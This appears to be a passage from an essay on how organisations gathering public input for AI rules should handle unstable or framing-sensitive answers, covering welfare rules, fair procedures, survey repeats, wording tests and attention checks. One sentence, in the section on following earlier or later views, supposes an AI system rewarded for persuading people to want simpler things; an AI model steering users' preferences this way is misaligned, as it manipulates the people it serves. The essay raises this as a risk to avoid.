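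Part of an answer may be stable even when the verdict is not. In earlier experiments, Andow found that framing had little or no effect on people's judgments about what counts for or against an act. However, in one experiment only 72% agreed that an innocent bystander's death counts against pushing them. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some people thought they were being asked whether pushing was wrong overall. With clearer instructions, about 90% agreed, roughly the share who correctly answered a simple question about which of three people was shortest.

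The volunteer may likewise be sure that dependents and years of life both matter, but unsure how to weigh them. Andow argues that framing can affect this weighing even if it changes nobody's verdict. Two people may agree that benefit fraud is wrong and that the state should support disabled people. If one feels strongly about fraud and the other about support, they will probably favour different rules for claiming benefits.

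The evidence for such changes in strength is less clear. In one of Andow's examples, people rated whether someone should open a trapdoor to stop a trolley. On a six-point scale, the average was 3.24 with one order of the cases and 2.12 with the other. Both averages are below the midpoint, but Demaree-Cotton reports that the share who opposed the act rose from 52% to 80%, so part of the shift came from people changing their verdict.

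### Only what holds in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel propose counting A as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is framed. A frame here is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the person evaluating the options treats as irrelevant, such as the layout, a default or an arbitrary number. In symbols:

A *P*\* B if and only if B ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every situation (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *X* contains both A and B

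*X* is the set of available options, *d* is the frame, and *C*(*X*, *d*) contains the options the person is willing to choose. *G* contains the situations the evaluator has chosen to count as evidence.

Suppose the volunteer chooses among three patients, and that the description lists either waiting time or life expectancy first:

| Patients available | Waiting time first | Life expectancy first |
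|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | B |

The volunteer never chooses C when A or B is available, so both rank above C. A and B remain unranked against each other, because the volunteer chooses each in one frame. Suppose a third frame includes a photograph of Patient C's children, and the volunteer always chooses C in that frame. If we count that frame, the rule no longer ranks any of the three patients. Adding frames can remove rankings but never create one between options the person has already chosen among.

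The strongest argument for this rule is that it never overrules the person's choice. If they willingly choose an option in an admissible frame, the rule doesn't rank any other available option above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property makes more comparisons. They also prove that, if the evidence includes choices from every finite set of options, the rankings can't form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

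The rule works well when framing affects an answer only within limits. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. The student would buy it at $10 and refuse it at $60 whichever number they saw. Both decisions count under the rule, but it gives no answer for prices between $16 and $56.

In moral cases, though, the rule may give no answer just where an organisation needs one. It is also sensitive to mistakes, since a single careless click on B counts as choosing B when A was available. Anyone applying it to real data would need to decide how many exceptions to ignore.

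The harder problem is who decides which frames to admit. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left and step in front of a car, a choice that doesn't show they wanted to be hit. Tests of knowledge, evidence from psychology or the person's own report of having missed something could all justify excluding a choice.

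Bernheim and Rangel object to letting the volunteer decide whether Thursday's or Friday's answer should count, because that decision is just another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular frame. If it conflicts with the earlier ones, the volunteer would have to choose again which to trust, and so on without end. This objection seems right when the conflict is about values. But if the volunteer says they misread Friday's description, that is useful evidence of a mistake.

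Deciding that two questions are equivalent can also be a value judgment. An organiser who thinks a photograph only distracts people will exclude it, while one who thinks it helps them appreciate what is at stake will include it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking how the conclusions change when a disputed situation is included or left out, which at least shows the organiser's influence.

### Letting a fair process decide

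If reflection and consistency leave the question open, a fair process might still settle it. Rawls contrasted a criminal trial with a fair bet. A trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, because there is a fact about who is guilty. In a fair bet, the correct distribution of winnings is whatever the bet produces. On a procedural view of unstable values, public input is partly like the bet. People might favour Patient A under one fair process and Patient B under another, and the result would have authority if it came from the process they had agreed to use.

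We accept elections on similar grounds, even though a different voting system might have produced a different winner. We do so partly because candidates know the rules beforehand and voters can reverse the result next time. Revel and Pénigaud are more cautious about AI tools that summarise public opinion. They argue that the results depend on how the tool is designed, so they should guide decisions, as a compass does, without binding anyone.

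One objection is that whoever designs the process then holds the power. In the town divided over coal, gas and wind, the person who set the order of votes could choose the winner without cheating. Similarly, a company could pilot two balanced briefings and keep the one that produced the result it liked, which would be unfair even if both briefings were fair.

Choosing the process before anyone knows the result would prevent this, as would picking at random from a list of acceptable processes. But someone still has to write the list. If participants wrote it, they would need a process for doing so, which leads to the same regress that Bernheim and Rangel found with choices about choices. Revel and Pénigaud recommend making the design choices explicit so that people can judge them and, where appropriate, consent to them. This limits the designer's power but doesn't remove it, since people may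 not realise how much a small choice matters.

### Should an AI system follow the earlier view or the later one?

Keswani and colleagues argue that when someone's moral views change, the preference an AI system should follow depends on whether the change is legitimate (for example, it came from further thought) or arbitrary (for example, it was caused by fatigue). The table extends this distinction to other causes.

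| Why the answer changed | Answer to follow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness or carelessness | One the person gave while paying attention | Can look like someone deliberately simplifying their views |
| Random variation around a settled view | The most frequent | Requires many answers under similar conditions |
| New facts or better arguments | The latest | Somebody chose which facts and arguments to present |
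| Equivalent wording | Only what holds in every version | Often leaves close cases undecided |
| A new way of life | Usually the latest, in the person's own affairs | The new values may be no better informed than the old ones |
| Manipulation, addiction or a lack of options | Often neither | The person may sincerely endorse the new view |

Keswani and colleagues note that existing training methods suit different kinds of inconsistency. Some give recent choices more weight, which suits legitimate changes, while others tolerate noisy answers, which suits random variation. Using the wrong method could lead a system to mistake the effects of fatigue for better judgment, or to dismiss a real change of mind as noise. For people who haven't yet formed a view, they suggest asking about more cases before training on their answers. For people who weigh many considerations each time, they suggest following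 current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies.

Even if we knew the cause of every change, we might disagree about which causes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that an AI system can sometimes aim for what a person would want if they knew more. But some changes don't involve learning or better reasoning. A person may take up an art form to come to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. Others may come to want less because they live under oppression and have few options.

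Always following the latest preference would ignore this difference. It could also reward a system for persuading people to want simpler things, because they would then be easier to satisfy. Always following the earliest preference would hold people to values they have outgrown. Averaging over time would still require someone to decide how much weight to give a person's past, present and future selves.

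One possible test is whether the person would have accepted the way their view changed, even if they disliked the new view. On Monday, the volunteer might agree that learning about transplants is a good reason to change their answer but being tired is not. This test can identify some manipulation. But people who grew up under oppression may accept the influences that shaped them, and others may reject an experience they would later value.

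Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems with broad roles. They propose that the people affected should negotiate and agree on standards appropriate to a system's role, and that the system should meet those standards instead. In their view, much human feedback already works this way, because a company that asks raters which response is more helpful is collecting judgments about a standard rather than finding out everything the raters want.

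They give the example of asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but it doesn't follow that they think the company should build one. Someone who would enjoy the chatbot but thinks the company shouldn't build it needn't have unstable preferences. Both answers can count, because they answer different questions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that recognises that some choices are hard and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. If a user prefers one career on Monday and another on Friday, the assistant can explain both and leave the choice to the user, without having to decide which preference is the real one. It should also let the user's values change without steering them.

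This approach avoids some conflicts, but others return when people choose which standards to adopt. People have to say what a good assistant does, and their answers may depend on how they are asked. The approach may still help, because people seem to agree more reliably about what matters than about how to weigh it, and a standard can require an assistant to point out a conflict without resolving it. But a hospital with one kidney has to choose who gets it. If its staff can't agree on whether having a dependent outweighs ten years of life, it needs another way to decide, such as waiting time or a lottery.

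## How can a process detect and limit these effects?

Before an organisation decides which of a person's conflicting answers should count, it needs to know how many of its rules the conflict affects. It can find out by building small experiments into the process. Some of these checks, such as randomising the order, also reduce the effect they measure, while others only reveal it.

### Repeated questions

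*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating the first question at the end of the survey, with the two options swapped left to right. People in its surveys chose between two candidates, migrants or housing projects with randomly assigned characteristics, much like the kidney pairs. In reruns of eight published studies, people made the same choice 73% to 81% of the time when asked again a few moments later. None of the 9,472 participants in the project reported noticing a repeat, including 134 who had to explain their last choice in writing.

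People recognise a repeated item more easily when it is a short statement such as "AI should be honest". Ghafouri and colleagues advise putting at least 20 other items between the two askings, or repeating the item in a different session. A repeat within minutes mostly detects slips and guesses, while one a week later also detects changes in what is on a person's mind.

The repeat rate can also be used to correct a total. If *R* is the share of repeated answers that match and everyone misreports with the same probability *τ*, then:

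*τ* = (1 − √(2*R* − 1)) / 2

corrected support = (observed support − *τ*) / (1 − 2*τ*)

The proposal discussed earlier missed a two-thirds cut-off with 64% of the vote. If 74.5% of repeated answers match, *τ* is 0.15 and corrected support is 0.49/0.70, or 70%, which is enough to pass.

The correction assumes that people have a true preference and that both sides misreport equally often. In the earlier example, where 60% supported A but many were embarrassed to say so, the correction would change the observed 47% to 46%, slightly further from the true figure. An organisation should therefore publish the corrected figure beside the raw one rather than in place of it.

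Clayton and colleagues can estimate the repeat rate from old surveys that didn't repeat any questions. They compare pairs of questions that the same person answered, plot how often the choices match against how many characteristics differ, and extend the line to zero differences. The estimate was close to the directly measured rate in all eight studies. The method works only for questions built from a fixed list of characteristics, so it would suit the kidney pairs but not votes on written statements.

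### Wording, order and format

Giving each wording to a random half of participants requires no extra answers, but writing two versions that mean the same thing is difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a matching pair, but reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete". They also call "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" logically equivalent, which is doubtful, because some people think honesty includes volunteering information. Having outsiders judge each pair before anyone sees the results would help.

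Showing the options to each person in a random order is easy online. It prevents a tendency to pick the first option from favouring any one option in the total, though individual answers may still depend on the order.

An organiser could compare response formats by having half the participants vote on a rule and the other half choose between AI responses that follow it and AI responses that break it. If 85% of the first group support "AI should never give medical advice" but most of the second group prefer the response that gives some, the rule's general wording has hidden a trade-off. This check takes more work, because someone has to write the AI responses.

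A question format that gets more consistent answers over time isn't necessarily better. Clayton and colleagues found that after about a week, people repeated 87% to 97% of their answers to direct questions about party and policy, compared with 79.5% of their choices between candidates. They still expect the choices to be more valid, because real decisions also involve trade-offs.

### "Undecided", practice and reasons

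In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) randomly gave some of 4,810 Americans a "don't know" option on eight political issues. The option changed the balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It mattered most on less prominent issues and for less informed people. People who had the option and still gave an opinion were more confident in their answers.

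A "no opinion" option may also give people an excuse not to think. Jon Krosnick and colleagues raised this concern in 2002 in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, and reported that the least educated people were the most likely to choose the option. Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, suggests leaving it out only if nearly everyone can be expected to have a view already. Few people have a view on how a chatbot should handle a particular request, so by that rule most AI consultations should include the option. They could also offer "I have no view" and "I think both sides are equally good" as separate answers.

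A repeated question should keep the same answer options. Elkjær and Wlezien asked some questions again without the "don't know" option, and one participant wrote to them that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

Practice questions take a few minutes per person and let people get used to the format before their answers count. It is unclear whether they help, because the participants who simplified their rules in the study by Keswani and colleagues may have been learning or just getting tired. An organiser could test this by giving practice questions to a random half of participants and comparing the two groups' switching rates a week later. The practice cases should vary, or they might push everyone towards the same consideration.

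Asking for reasons is most useful before the main survey. Clayton and colleagues recommend having a small group take a draft survey and then explain what they understood each question to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 such interviews. These could reveal that people read "helpful" in two ways, which can't be detected by repeating the question. Reasons are much weaker evidence that an answer is genuine, since most people in Wu's experiment didn't object when asked to justify a choice they hadn't made.

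### A second panel and a vote on the draft

A second, independent panel tests the whole process, including the moderators and the first examples that participants see. It also takes more work than any other check, roughly doubling the total. The new runs by Clayton and colleagues are encouraging, with a median correlation of 0.9 between the original estimates and the new ones. But those panels answered the same questions as the originals, and panels that write their own statements could differ more.

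A cheaper version is to split 1,000 people into two panels of 500 with separate moderators. Some differences between the two panels' lists would be due to chance. For example, a rule with 62% support in the population would miss a 60% cut-off in a panel of 500 about 18% of the time.

Showing participants the draft rules can catch mistakes researchers made when merging or rewording their statements. But people tend to agree with what they read, and may not notice that a rule differs from what they voted for. I would have them choose between the draft and a rival version without knowing which is which. The organiser could also reverse the meaning of one rule for a small random group and tell them afterwards. If that group approves the reversed rule as readily as others approve the real one, approval of the draft is only weak evidence that it reflects participants' views.

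### A design for 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people vote on 40 proposed rules, and a rule needs 60% support:

1. Fifteen other people test the draft questions and explain what they think each one means.
2. Everyone votes on the rules in random order, with an "undecided" option. Twenty of the rules have two wordings, and a computer assigns each person one of them at random, separately for each rule.
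3. A week later, the organiser invites 250 randomly chosen people back, expecting about 200 to come. They vote again on five rules, with the same wording as before.
4. Everyone compares the draft with a rival version.

About 500 people see each wording. The smallest difference that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level and with opinion near an even split, is:

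(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 2.80 × 0.0316 = 0.089

That is about 9 percentage points, so the design would detect an effect as large as the one Rugg found for "forbid" and "allow", but would usually miss the more typical effects of a few points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,400 people per wording. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if wording never mattered, so a single surprising result needs checking with new people.

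If 15% of the 200 returning participants switch on a rule, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.049

The true switching rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. The margin of error would be 7 points with 100 people and about 2 with 1,000. All 200 people should get the same five rules, because spreading the repeats over 25 rules would leave only 40 people revisiting each one and raise the margin to 11 points.

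The five should include some rules near the cut-off, where switched answers could change the result, and some with clear majorities for comparison. Clayton and colleagues found that repeat rates hardly varied between ordinary pairs of options, which would justify using one rate for a whole survey. But in the kidney studies, people were much less consistent on hard pairs than on easy ones, so I wouldn't assume one rate fits every rule.

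### Reporting the results

A single percentage for each rule leaves out most of what these checks reveal. The table shows a fuller report with invented figures for four of the five repeated rules.

| An AI system should... | First wording | Second wording | Switching rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a user's factual mistakes | 84% | 81% | 6% | Adopted |
| Refuse to say who should win an election | 66% | 54% | 19% | Depends on wording |
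| Tell users when they have been chatting for hours | 61% | 59% | 17% | Too close to call |
| Agree with whatever the user says | 12% | 14% | 5% | Rejected |

Each level of support has a margin of error of about 4 points or less. Support for the election rule is clearly above the 60% cut-off with one wording and clearly below it with the other, so whether the rule is adopted depends on the procedure. Support for the rule about long chats also falls on both sides of the cut-off, but chance could easily explain that.

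Before it sees the results, the organiser should decide what happens to marked rules. It could leave them out, send them to a discussion, or adopt them for a year and ask again. It should also label rules that nobody voted on twice as "not tested" in the report, so that readers don't assume the answers were stable.

### Dropping inconsistent participants

Many researchers remove people whose answers look careless. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) describes a survey that repeated some items to identify such people. The researchers excluded anyone whose two answers to a repeated item differed by two or more points on more than two occasions. After this and another check, 307 of 339 people remained.

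Filtering out people who answer inconsistently can help because random answers pull every result towards 50% and can defeat a popular rule. But people may also change their answers because they find the question hard. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the steadiest group relied on the fewest characteristics. Keeping only people like them would shift influence from those who weigh many considerations to those who decide based on one.

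Filtering out inconsistent participants can also remove some groups more than others. Clayton and colleagues often found younger, non-white and male participants less consistent. In one experiment on choosing news articles, people under 25 repeated about 65% of their choices and people aged 55 or over about 86%. If everyone repeated choices at exactly their age group's rate, dropping anyone who changed at least two of five answers would remove 57% of the younger group and 15% of the older one. Ghafouri and colleagues found that no personal trait predicted inconsistency well among 97 raters. They measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme, which may explain the different result.

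Five repeats per person are too few to decide whom to exclude, since Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20. The design above can still show which rules get unstable answers.

Attention checks, which ask people to follow a specific instruction, are a more direct test of carelessness, but they are also unreliable. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) examined an experiment with four checks and found correlations of only 0.41 to 0.47 between people's results on different checks, so many people passed one and failed another. They warn that keeping only those who pass can substantially bias the results. They show that three checks are enough to estimate how many people were attentive, and how a treatment affected those people, without identifying them. Their method assumes that, among people with the same attentiveness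 and background, failing one check doesn't make failing another more or less likely. This is unlikely to hold if all three checks are nearly the same trick question.

Excluding participants who fail an attention check sometimes makes little difference. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey on AI regulation, about 61% of participants passed the check. Dropping the rest left the results essentially unchanged, with slightly stronger preferences, as we would expect if inattentive people mostly added noise.

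Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters from training data, or giving them less weight, produces better models. Wu's experiments give some reason to care about unstable answers. Wu trained models to score responses and reversed some of the human choices they learned from. Reversing the 30% of choices that were closest calls nearly eliminated the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. But Wu reversed every choice in the targeted group, whereas a hesitant rater would get only some of them wrong, and the experiment did not remove any raters. A direct test would be to train one model on everyone's ratings and another on the same number of ratings left after filtering, then see which better predicts the choices of new people, including inconsistent ones.

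Down-weighting is gentler than exclusion, but it still gives less say to people who find the questions hard. Until someone shows a benefit, I think a public process should exclude people only for clear carelessness, such as answering faster than anyone could read, under a rule set beforehand. It should also publish the results with and without the excluded people. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) notes that most published studies release only "cleaned" data, which prevents readers from checking what the cleaning did.

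### The cost of checking

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that such checks are too expensive for large projects, and reply that repeating even a small subset is informative. In their example, a project buys 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The design above repeats a smaller share, 2.5%, because 200 people voting again on five rules adds 1,000 votes to 40,000. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, a ten-minute return session for 200 people would cost $400 before recruitment fees.

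Their estimate for alternative wordings is less convincing. They allow perhaps two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which is far too little to check that both versions mean the same thing. At half an hour per pair, 20 pairs would take ten hours, which is manageable for a consultation, but 1,000 pairs for a training dataset would take 500 hours.

Re-asking a small subset detects only large differences. With 200 people, it can distinguish a switching rate of 15% from one of 30%, but not from one of 18%. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how little checking is enough to improve the data meaningfully. For a public process, the amount needed depends on whether the result could change a decision. A rule with 90% support would stay above the cut-off under most changes of wording, so money for checking is better spent on rules near the cut-off.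 Even a project with no money to spare can randomise the order and repeat one question at the end.
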